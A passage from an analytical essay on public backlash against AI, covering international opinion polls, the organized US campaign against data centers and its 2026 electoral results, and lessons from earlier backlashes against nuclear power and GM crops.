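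AI has not become that partisan. Its leading companies are mostly based in California, a Democratic state, and data centers anger residents of Republican counties too. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation rose from 53 to 58 percent, but each survey included about 500 Republicans, so the rise could be due to chance. Republican politicians could also lose voters by siding too openly with the industry. The governor of Texas apparently recognized this when he ordered closer scrutiny of data centers.

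Voters need to see a difference between the parties on AI before it can decide their votes, and the easiest way to create one is for Democrats to run against AI. But regulation could then lose its Republican supporters, making it harder to pass a safety law that needs votes from both parties.

### Would a backlash spread beyond a few rich countries?

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and found that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Britain, Canada, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands and New Zealand also ranked near the top for worry (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A Gallup scientist told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon",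 though he had not yet seen results for France or Germany.

Other international surveys mostly show the same pattern. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people were more excited about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervous in Europe and North America. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries and reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income ones. British unease also predates ChatGPT. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reviewed surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that Americans and Britons were more concerned than optimistic overall.

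Wealth can't be the whole explanation, though. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea, which is much richer than Brazil. Brazil's result also doesn't fit well with Ipsos's finding that Latin America is excited about AI, perhaps because Ipsos and Pew ask different questions. In every country Pew surveyed, at most three in ten adults said they were mainly excited.

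A mass backlash in the next few years would therefore probably begin in the English-speaking democracies or parts of Europe, and it might not spread further. Unease alone would not be enough. The French distrusted their government's assurances about nuclear power but had few ways to stop its reactors. South Koreans might become less calm about AI after a wave of layoffs, because most of these surveys measure what people expect from AI rather than what it has already done to them.

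A backlash confined to a few countries could still have wide effects. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most-used models, so a law that changed how American companies test theirs would also affect users in Brazil or India. A British or Dutch movement would have less influence over how companies train models, unless it won a change in European rules that American companies found easier to follow everywhere than only in Europe. None of these movements would have much influence over Chinese developers.

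### People who use AI and still want rules

Americans have grown more negative about AI while using it much more. Between April and November 2025, the share using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the share who never used it personally fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37 to 51 percent in the same year that the share expecting harm from it rose by 11 points. Only 21 percent trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as before.

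Dislike of AI could still be serious even though people keep using it, because the people who use it most are not the ones who dislike it most. Annenberg grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| June and July 2026 | Never used it | Used it a little | Used it heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative effect on the country | 54 percent | 40 percent | 29 percent |
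| Expect a positive effect on the country | 9 percent | 14 percent | 29 percent |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 percent | 70 percent | 63 percent |

Heavy users are evenly divided about what AI will do to the country, while people who never use it are overwhelmingly pessimistic. Gallup's international survey also found that frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry about it less. Neither survey shows whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who like it use it more. If using AI does make people like it more, something else has so far outweighed that effect in the United States.

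Nearly two-thirds of heavy AI users want more regulation, almost the same share as among people who never use it. Someone can depend on ChatGPT at work and still think its maker needs an outside auditor, just as drivers support safety rules for cars. Wider use may therefore make people less pessimistic about AI without reducing support for safety rules by much. But it makes a boycott or ban less likely, because more people would lose something they rely on.

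Heavy AI users are about as likely as everyone else to oppose data centers in their own area. Among all of Annenberg's respondents, that opposition rose 12 points in four months, while their general view of AI barely changed.

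## How opposition to data centers became organized

Americans have organized against data centers far more than against any other part of the AI industry. Until 2024 the opposition was mostly separate zoning disputes. By the middle of 2026, 843 groups in 49 states opposed data centers, and New York's governor had launched a statewide moratorium on the largest new ones. That November, candidates who had promised moratoriums won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

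### What the counts measure

Most of the figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, which sells reports on the political risks to data center projects. The table combines its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, with its *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*. The last row comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

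| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | At least 12 | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $152 or $156 billion | 396 in 42 states |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

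The project count for 2025 comes from Fortune (2026), and the numbers of groups for December and March come from a later Fortune article (2026). The same Data Center Watch report gives both values for 2025 without explanation.

The dollar totals overstate how much building the opponents prevented. The first report's $64 billion total included $18 billion in blocked projects, $14 billion of which was a single project in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby in August, with the mayor's support. One delayed project in Prince William County, Virginia, accounted for another $24.7 billion, so two projects made up 60 percent of the total. The "delayed" category also includes projects whose developers are still seeking approval, and some that have won it. Data Center Watch cautions that power supply, regulation and market conditions also delay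 projects.

The number of groups probably did grow, but by less than the table suggests. The first count covered only the 28 states where large technology companies were planning big data centers, while later counts covered more of the country. Opponents are also easier to find once their group has a name and a Facebook page.

Heatmap, an energy news outlet, counts only cancellations. It recorded two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). By October, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the value of projects canceled in 2026 well above Data Center Watch's total for the first half of the year, even though Data Center Watch also counts delays. Heatmap's figure covers three more months. It also draws on financial information as well as public records,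 so it may include the value of projects that Data Center Watch could not estimate.

It is unclear whether opposition was still gaining strength late in the year. Data Center Watch counted fewer affected projects in spring 2026 than in winter, and only ten more groups. But the firm Relae found 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, twice as many as before (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) values them at $64 billion, which is unrelated to the identical figure from 2025. With so few projects, one or two huge ones can reverse the trend in dollars, so the number of projects is the better guide.

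### One town's campaign, and the groups behind the others

Diode Ventures proposed the Harper Road Technology Park, a $1.5 billion data center in Peculiar, Missouri. Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, objecting to the buildings' appearance, the noise, and the effect on home values. By June 2024 they were pressing the town's elected board of aldermen, which sent the proposal back to the planning committee in August. On October 3 the planning commission announced that it would remove data centers from the town's zoning code from October 17. The change left Diode with no legal way to build, and residents did not need a referendum to get it.

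Most campaigns begin as small groups with no legal structure that form around a single project, according to Data Center Watch. They find members through social media and petitions, and fill public meetings with comments. They have little money, but their members are local voters, and a few hundred votes can decide a town board seat. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for backing a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. Residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported Amazon's project there.

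Older organizations supplied resources that the neighbors lacked. A local conservation group can hire a lawyer and keep a case going for years after residents have tired of meetings. Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025) describes how the Coalition to Protect Prince William County joined with the Piedmont Environmental Council, the Sierra Club and the National Parks Conservation Association to form the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. Its founders wanted a place for groups to share what they had learned, and by early 2025 it coordinated 41 organizations. As McCarthy and Zald would have predicted, the opposition drew on existing organizations, almost none of which began with an interest in AI.

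In Ohio, a newer bipartisan group, Conserve Ohio, worked across towns from the start. It helped campaigns in ten cities and villages write limits on large data centers into their charters, and all ten succeeded (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A town that copies its neighbor's petition needs much less expertise than the first town did, which may be why the number of groups could double in three months.

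On July 18, 2026, opponents held protests around the country. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026) includes a picture of the one in New Port Richey, Florida. Online support also came from well beyond the affected towns. In the spring, one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, while the 23 petitions that Data Center Watch found between 2022 and early 2025 had about 31,000 in total. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and one that spreads widely doesn't mean that many people would attend a meeting.

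### What sets people off

Residents usually first hear about a data center when a developer asks to rezone farmland near their homes. The building may cover hundreds of acres, and its cooling fans and backup generators make noise. Water worries people most in dry places. Clayton Tucker, who won the November election for Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling water supplies. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water when it banned data centers through 2031, although nobody had proposed one there.

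Secrecy makes opponents angrier. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn that their representatives have been negotiating for months with a company they aren't allowed to name. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), these agreements have led to calls for more disclosure, and some states have restricted them. A developer may want secrecy to stop landowners from raising their prices, but residents who feel tricked are less likely to believe what the company later tells them about water or noise.

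Tax breaks also anger people who live far from the site. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same officials closing their schools and giving billions to data centers. Supporters usually respond that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. Construction employs many people, but a finished data center needs few workers for its size, so the town has to live with the building after most of the jobs have gone.

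Opposition also comes from both parties. In early 2025, Republicans made up 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed a large project in their district. Conservatives tended to object to tax breaks and progressives to environmental damage, and both worried about the power grid. A group can therefore recruit members who disagree on most other issues.

### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

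Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said that consumers pay when the grid needs improving. But Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, reports that data centers did not raise electricity bills through 2024, though some later studies find increases.

Both findings can be right, because a large new customer affects bills in opposite ways. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each kilowatt-hour carries a grid charge of 10 cents. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If connecting it adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, the charge becomes

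$$\frac{\$1.1\text{ billion}}{12\text{ billion kWh}} \approx 9.2 \text{ cents},$$

and everyone else's bill falls. If connecting it adds $400 million, the charge rises to about 11.7 cents. In this invented case, the other customers gain as long as the extra cost stays below $200 million. They can still lose if the utility offers the data center a special discount.

Early data centers could often use capacity that the grid already had. As more arrive, utilities are more likely to have to build new power lines and plants. Data centers also compete with other buyers for electricity, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. Fortune cites projected increases in wholesale power costs of 6 to 29 percent by 2030. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, that would raise a $150 monthly bill by roughly 3 to 15 percent, or $4.50 to $22.

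Campaigners were probably wrong to blame data centers for most of the electricity price increases people had seen by 2024, but their fear of increases over the next few years is reasonable. Voters in 2026 couldn't easily tell which increases data centers had caused. Energy prices had risen sharply during the war with Iran, and a new data center nearby was much easier to blame than the oil market. Local figures matter more than national ones because a data center's effect on prices depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for the new lines.

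### Why permits gave opponents power

An AI company can release a model to millions of people without permission, but to build a data center it may need new zoning, a site plan, a power connection and a water supply, and it often wants a tax break. Local bodies make most of these decisions, usually after a public hearing, and Data Center Watch notes that even a friendly White House can do little about them.

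A developer needs every approval, so opponents can stop a project by blocking any one of them. Suppose a project requires five approvals, each with a 90 percent chance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all five is $0.9^5$, or about 59 percent. If residents lower each chance to 80 percent, it drops to 33 percent. Real decisions aren't independent, since a council that likes a project tends to keep liking it, but the example shows why moderate pressure at many hearings can greatly reduce a project's chance of approval.

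Opponents have also learned to keep fighting a project after losing a decision. In Fairfax County, Virginia, residents near the proposed Plaza 500 data center won an indefinite delay in 2022. When the developer applied again and got initial approval in 2024, residents began opposing the electrical substation and power lines the data center would need. In Prince William County, opponents sued after their defeat, and they appealed when a judge dismissed one suit in October 2024.

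Local permitting does not stop every data center. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later anyway. Some land is already zoned for data centers. After the planning commission in Henrico County, Virginia, deferred one project, the developer withdrew it and proposed a smaller building on a part of the site that needed no rezoning. A company that is refused in one county can also apply in another.

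Developers are finding it harder to avoid opposition by moving to another town, because towns have started to act before anyone applies. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused construction for six months after developers approached its neighbors. When one town passes a ban, nearby towns without bans become more attractive to developers, which gives those towns a reason to pass their own. British supermarkets put similar pressure on one another over genetically modified ingredients.

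States can block data centers across far more land at once. Lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch, and its governor vetoed a moratorium. New York's legislature passed one, and Governor Kathy Hochul launched the country's first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that technology companies use. The pause lasts a year, which gives officials time to write rules but is short compared with the life of the buildings. Maine may follow, since Hannah Pingree, who won the governorship in November, has called for a pause.

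### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the same total, including 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Supporters of restrictions won all but one of the 41.

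Other counts differ, mostly because they cover different periods or kinds of measure. Ruddock writes of thirteen states but links to a list covering all of 2026, so the extra three probably voted earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists measures decided before November separately and includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers, which gives a lower number than a looser rule would.

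Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for industrial developments, including data centers. Harwood is the one town that news reports described as voting in favor of data centers, but its residents did not vote on whether they wanted one, and they may simply have disliked red tape.

The measures counted in the 40 to 1 score also differed in scope and legal force. Granville, Urbana and Piqua were among the Ohio towns that approved outright bans, while Defiance and Conneaut banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin required voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. Several of the questions in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, so officials may ignore the results.

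Places where residents had already organized were the most likely to hold a vote, so we can't infer from these results how the average American town would decide. But some of the Ohio bans passed with more than 70 percent of the vote, and opposition in the state was evidently not limited to people who lived beside a site. A Bowling Green State University poll the month before found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

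### Did data centers help the Democrats win?

Democrats took both houses of Congress and flipped the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Mansoor (2026) notes in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised moratoriums. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that 32 of 34 winning governors wanted stronger regulation or restrictions and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

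These victories are weak evidence that voters oppose data centers. Voters were also angry about the price of groceries and gas, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration agents, as Ruddock acknowledges, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. Hardly any voters named AI as the main reason for their choice. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that worries about data centers probably did not flip many votes.

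*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis that seems to contradict this, which found that the lawmakers who had backed data centers most strongly were the most likely to lose. But if most of those lawmakers were Republicans, they would have lost more often in a Democratic year even if no voter had cared about data centers. A better test would compare Republicans in similar seats who took different positions on data centers. Tucker says the issue was critical to his win in Texas. He may be right, but winning candidates are poor judges of why they won, and other Democrats also won in Texas that night.

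Georgia offers better evidence because one of its elections was largely about electricity. Its five-member elected Public Service Commission regulates what the state's main power company may charge. Republicans had controlled the commission for decades. Democrats flipped two seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centers on bills was a prominent issue, and a third in November 2026, which gave them control. The 2025 results are stronger evidence than the 2026 result because they came a year before the national wave. Even so, people angry about their bills may vote against the commissioners whether or not data centers are the cause.

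Utah had a similar case within the Republican Party. A proposed data center in Box Elder County helped unseat two county commissioners and the president of the state senate, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In a Republican primary, voters can punish a politician over a data center without helping the Democrats, so the issue may decide more primaries than general elections.

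The campaigns changed what politicians promised. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent took a harder line. He then endorsed a moratorium and an end to the sales tax exemption, and won. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused new grid connections in August and called for an audit of data centers, but lost. Neither case shows that the candidate's position decided the race, but both men evidently thought it was dangerous to look friendly to the industry.

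### What the industry's money bought

Political advertising about data centers grew quickly, although the published totals measure different things. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) counted more than $45 million from January to August in races for governor and Congress, split almost evenly between the parties. Just before the election, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported a much larger total in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*. Afterwards, the Associated Press reported over $380 million for television ads by campaigns of every size, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. These totals include any ad that mentions data centers, even if it is mostly about something else.

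In NPR's sample, both parties mostly ran against data centers, saying they got too many tax breaks and raised electricity bills. Leading the Future, the fund that wants fewer limits on AI, was therefore opposing candidates who could use their own money to campaign on a popular grievance. Ruddock reports that the fund's network spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona with little success. An affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio, where one analysis put its television spending at $2.54 million or more. Sherrod Brown, who had called his opponent "the face of data centers", won the Senate race there.

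The fund's spending may still have made some candidates more cautious about AI regulation, and it might have achieved more in a year when the president's party was popular. Money also tends to matter more in primaries and legislative committees, which few people watch, than in a Senate race where both sides spend heavily. But the industry could not buy public approval for its data centers. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the towns where it builds and asked lawmakers to write clear rules for the industry.

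### The attacks of April 2026

A few people turned to violence, attacking the homes of Sam Altman and an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data center. Altman runs a company that could pay for guards, but the councilman was a local official, and many other officials would soon face the same decision he had.

Jasmine Sun's comparison with the killing of a health insurance executive suggests that some of the public might sympathize, but it doesn't measure how many Americans approved of shooting at a councilman. PauseAI already banned lawbreaking, and the campaigns against data centers kept to hearings, petitions, lawsuits and elections. They held their July protests three months after the shooting.

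Any damage the attacks did to those campaigns had faded by November, when the campaigns won nearly every local vote. The number of groups barely grew in the quarter of the attacks, but it had just doubled, and few states were left to expand into. The greater danger may be to local government. A council member who fears being shot might block a good project or resign, and one more attack could lead voters to associate peaceful campaigners with the gunman. Groups that have spent years getting to know their local officials have the most to lose.

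### How much of this is about AI?

Egan, who writes for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, sees little hostility to technology in these campaigns. Communities have fought fracking, wind farms and power lines for many of the same reasons, including land, water, noise and the price of electricity. Data Center Watch also found in early 2025 that the opposition was largely about local concerns. It cited a survey in which most Americans supported building data centers in general but were skeptical of one in their own community.

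Annenberg's 2026 polling supports this view. Heavy users of AI object to data centers at least as much as everyone else, though they would object less if dislike of AI were the main reason for opposition. Opposition also rose while opinions of AI barely changed, so something about the data centers themselves must have caused most of the increase.

Some evidence points the other way, including what Buchanan heard in focus groups. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that opponents are also angry about the power of technology companies, and that blocking a building is a tangible way to fight back. Half a million people signed a petition about one site in Tennessee, which they would not have done if they had cared only about noise near their own homes. But anger at powerful companies is not quite the same as fear of AI, since people could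 feel the same way about an online retailer's warehouse.

Polls that offer a list of reasons for opposing data centers can mislead, because an opponent may select water use, utility bills and AI all at once, and campaigners learn to cite whichever reason a zoning board can legally consider. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a car factory that used the same land, water and power. Those who would accept the factory but not the data center object to AI or to the companies behind it.

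On present evidence, most of the opposition comes from concern about effects on local residents, much of the rest from resentment of big technology companies, and only a little from fear of what AI models might do. Developers could probably satisfy many of the people concerned about local effects by paying for their own power lines, giving up secret agreements and building farther from homes. People who resent the companies would be harder to win over, and a large enough wave of layoffs could give them new allies in towns that already have an organized group with some experience of winning.

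## Did earlier backlashes make the technology safer?

Opponents of data centers have shown they can win, but winning does not always make a technology safer. Earlier movements left rules that lasted for decades, long enough to see whether the rules became stricter, whether harm fell, and what was lost. The table also includes thalidomide, a sedative that injured thousands of children before birth, because it led to one of the better laws.

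| Case | Did rules become stricter? | Did harm fall? | What was lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes, in 1971 and again after 1979 | Probably, at reactors that were already running | New reactors, and lives to pollution from coal |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe | Yes | Nobody had confirmed any harm to health | Nearly all GM farming in Europe |
| Textile machines in England | No, Parliament repealed old protections | Only after a different campaign won a law in 1833 | Lives, and the craftsmen's legal protection |
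| Medicines in the United States | Yes, in 1962 | Yes | Some useful drugs arrived later or never |

### How American reactors became harder to license

Until 1975 one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. A utility needed a permit to build a plant and later a license to run it. The commission held a public hearing before it granted the permit, and neighbors could ask for another before it granted the license. The hearings dealt mostly with radiation. When residents complained that a plant would warm a river or a bay, the commission said it had no authority over that.

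A dispute over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland changed this. A law that took effect in 1970 told federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The commission then wrote rules that let its hearing boards ignore any environmental question nobody had raised. Opponents of the plant sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental costs against benefits itself, at every stage, whether or not anyone objected. Licensing slowed sharply while the commission rewrote its rules. From then on, opponents could also argue about cooling water, other sources of electricity and whether the region needed the power at all.

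The ruling mainly protected water and wildlife. It did little to prevent reactor accidents, and the Calvert Cliffs plant still opened in 1975. But public hearings could improve safety when opponents knew the subject. In 1972 and 1973 the commission spent more than a hundred days hearing evidence on whether emergency cooling systems would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the government's own experts, some of whom turned out to share its doubts, and the commission tightened its standards.

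The rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island dealt more directly with its causes. A valve had stuck open, and operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread what was happening inside the reactor. A valve had stuck open in much the same way eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to them. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better training and clearer control rooms. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and circulates reports of incidents. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, called the companies "hostages of each other" because another accident at any plant could have shut down every plant.

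Industry figures suggest that the reforms worked. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. Companies also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, so the reforms don't explain the whole decline. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this alone is weak evidence that reactors became safer.

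Another safety rule from the same period gave local governments a way to block nuclear plants. From 1980, a plant needed a workable evacuation plan for the surrounding area, which normally required local government's help. In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island decided that the area around the new Shoreham plant could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in any plan. New York's governor supported the county. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. The county may have been right about evacuation, but its refusal left residents relying on oil-burning power plants, and the rule did not require anyone to compare the danger of burning oil with that of a nuclear accident.

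### How much did safety rules add to the cost?

American reactors became more expensive as companies gained experience building them, whereas new technologies usually get cheaper. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a new plant rose by a factor of about 2.15. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

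To find out why, they broke the cost of one standard design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. About 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineers' time, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from labor and materials for the plant itself. A 1988 government database lists the spread of new safety rules, repeated design changes in response, work that crews had to redo, and low morale as causes. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

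Eash-Gates and colleagues could measure this for only one component, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and checks that directly slowed the work. Poor management also contributed. A survey at six plants found that workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because tools or materials had not arrived.

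Nobody knows how much of the rise in the price of nuclear power safety rules caused. The 30 percent figure is for the containment building, which made up only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's total cost in the years studied. The true share for that building could be well above 30 percent, because some of the other increases in its cost also served safety. By 2017, for example, a new design had made the steel shell five times thicker, partly so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help. Costs had begun rising before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't be the only cause.

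Local opposition seems to have raised costs as well. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that those with stronger environmental politics had more expensive nuclear plants but not more expensive coal plants. If high wages or land prices in those states were the reason, coal plants should have cost more there too. The study calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because nuclear and coal plants differ in many ways that could interact with a state's politics.

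A writer at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technology and economic growth, credits containment buildings and similar engineering with helping to prevent casualties at Three Mile Island, but objects to a licensing process that gave regulators no reason to balance costs against benefits. The history mostly supports him. Training operators and sharing incident reports cost little compared with redesigning a half-built plant, and they probably prevented more accidents.

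### What replaced the missing reactors

A regulator that refuses a reactor does not have to count the deaths caused by whatever generates the electricity instead. In the best-studied case, Germany quickly shut down about half its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and planned to close the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

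They used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and imported electricity had made up most of the difference. An earlier version of the research, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, gave a figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion, over 70 percent of it from those deaths. That implies a value of roughly

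$$\frac{0.7 \times \$12\text{ billion}}{1{,}100} \approx \$7.6\text{ million}$$

for each death, so someone who chose a lower value would get a much smaller total. The estimate would also be too high if the closures led Germany to build wind and solar power faster. And the phase-out removed some risk of a German nuclear accident, although Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to overestimate that risk greatly for the closures to be worth their cost.

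Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, attempted a much larger calculation for the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. They compared how fast 34 countries added reactors before and after it, and found that the average country added 0.301 fewer a year afterwards. Over 38 years that comes to

$$0.301 \times 34 \times 38 \approx 389 \text{ reactors that nobody built.}$$

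The paper then uses satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how much cleaner the air became in the city nearest a new nuclear plant. From this, it estimates a gain of about 816,000 years of life per plant, or 318 million in total.

The total is much less reliable than the German estimate. It assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at the old pace for nearly four decades. It attributes 173 missing reactors in the United States alone to Chernobyl, although utilities there had stopped ordering new ones in 1978. Most of the American plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered long before, so the industry looked healthier just before Chernobyl than it was. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as one factor among several. Makarin and colleagues themselves warn against taking the figure literally, because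 their pollution data begin only in 2001 and a nuclear plant may have had a different effect on the air before then. The figure also leaves out the benefit of having fewer meltdowns, which they could not estimate.

Two of their other findings are more useful. First, democracies that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running longer. The average reactor in these countries became nearly four years older compared with reactors elsewhere, and older reactors of early designs have more accidents. A movement that blocks new plants but leaves old ones open can therefore make a country's nuclear industry more dangerous. Second, the nuclear industry's competitors used the public's fear. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and British members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions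 gave more speeches against it. The British members did not start speaking more about health or clean air in general, so a sudden interest in public safety probably doesn't explain the change.

Chernobyl made some reactors safer. Engineers upgraded the other Soviet reactors of the same type, whose design flaw Soviet officials had kept from their operators, and governments agreed to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that the public came to link nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy. The upgrades and the notification agreement addressed those failings. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, but this didn't address them because Italian reactors had a different design.

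### How Europe came to regulate a breeding method

European rules on GM crops had less chance of improving safety, because nobody had confirmed that the crops on sale were harming anyone's health. When governments halted approvals in 1999, they asked for stricter laws. A 2001 directive then required a risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism into the environment, followed by monitoring and a new approval within ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added a separate approval for GM food and animal feed, and required companies to label GM products and trace them from the farm onward.

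These laws apply to an organism if someone has altered its genes in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Regulators therefore consider first how breeders made a plant, and only then what the plant does. The 2001 directive exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because breeders had used them for decades. European farmers therefore need no GM approval to grow sunflowers that resist a weedkiller because of a random mutation. A sunflower with the same resistance from an inserted gene would need a full assessment, even though farmers would spray the same weedkiller on both.

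The labeling rules followed similar logic. Oil from GM soybeans needs a label even if no test can distinguish it from ordinary oil, but milk from a cow that ate GM soybeans does not. The labels may still help shoppers who object to GM farming in principle, but shoppers can learn very little about safety from them.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's restrictions on GM crops at the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a panel found that Europe had delayed approvals without good reason and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether Europe's approval laws were legal. Europe had already resumed approvals in 2004, and some governments continued to oppose the crops.

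In 2015 the European Union stopped trying to make its members agree on GM crops. A new directive let each country ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy, and more than half soon did so for all or part of their territory. This was more honest than pretending that every objection concerned health, and it let governments that wanted GM imports stop fighting over what their neighbors grew. Although Europe has largely avoided growing GM crops, it still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

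The focus on method caused more trouble when scientists learned to make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that these plants fell under the GM laws, while plants altered with radiation, which changes genes at random, stayed exempt. The European Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted it on June 17, 2026.

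The reform creates two categories. Plants with only a few changes, of a kind that ordinary breeding could have produced, will count as conventional plants once officials have checked them. All other plants made with the new techniques stay under the GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Another version of the Parliament's press release, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift toward judging plants by their final genetics and "not how they were made". But the Parliament also insisted on keeping plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides out of the easier category, a restriction based on what the plants do.

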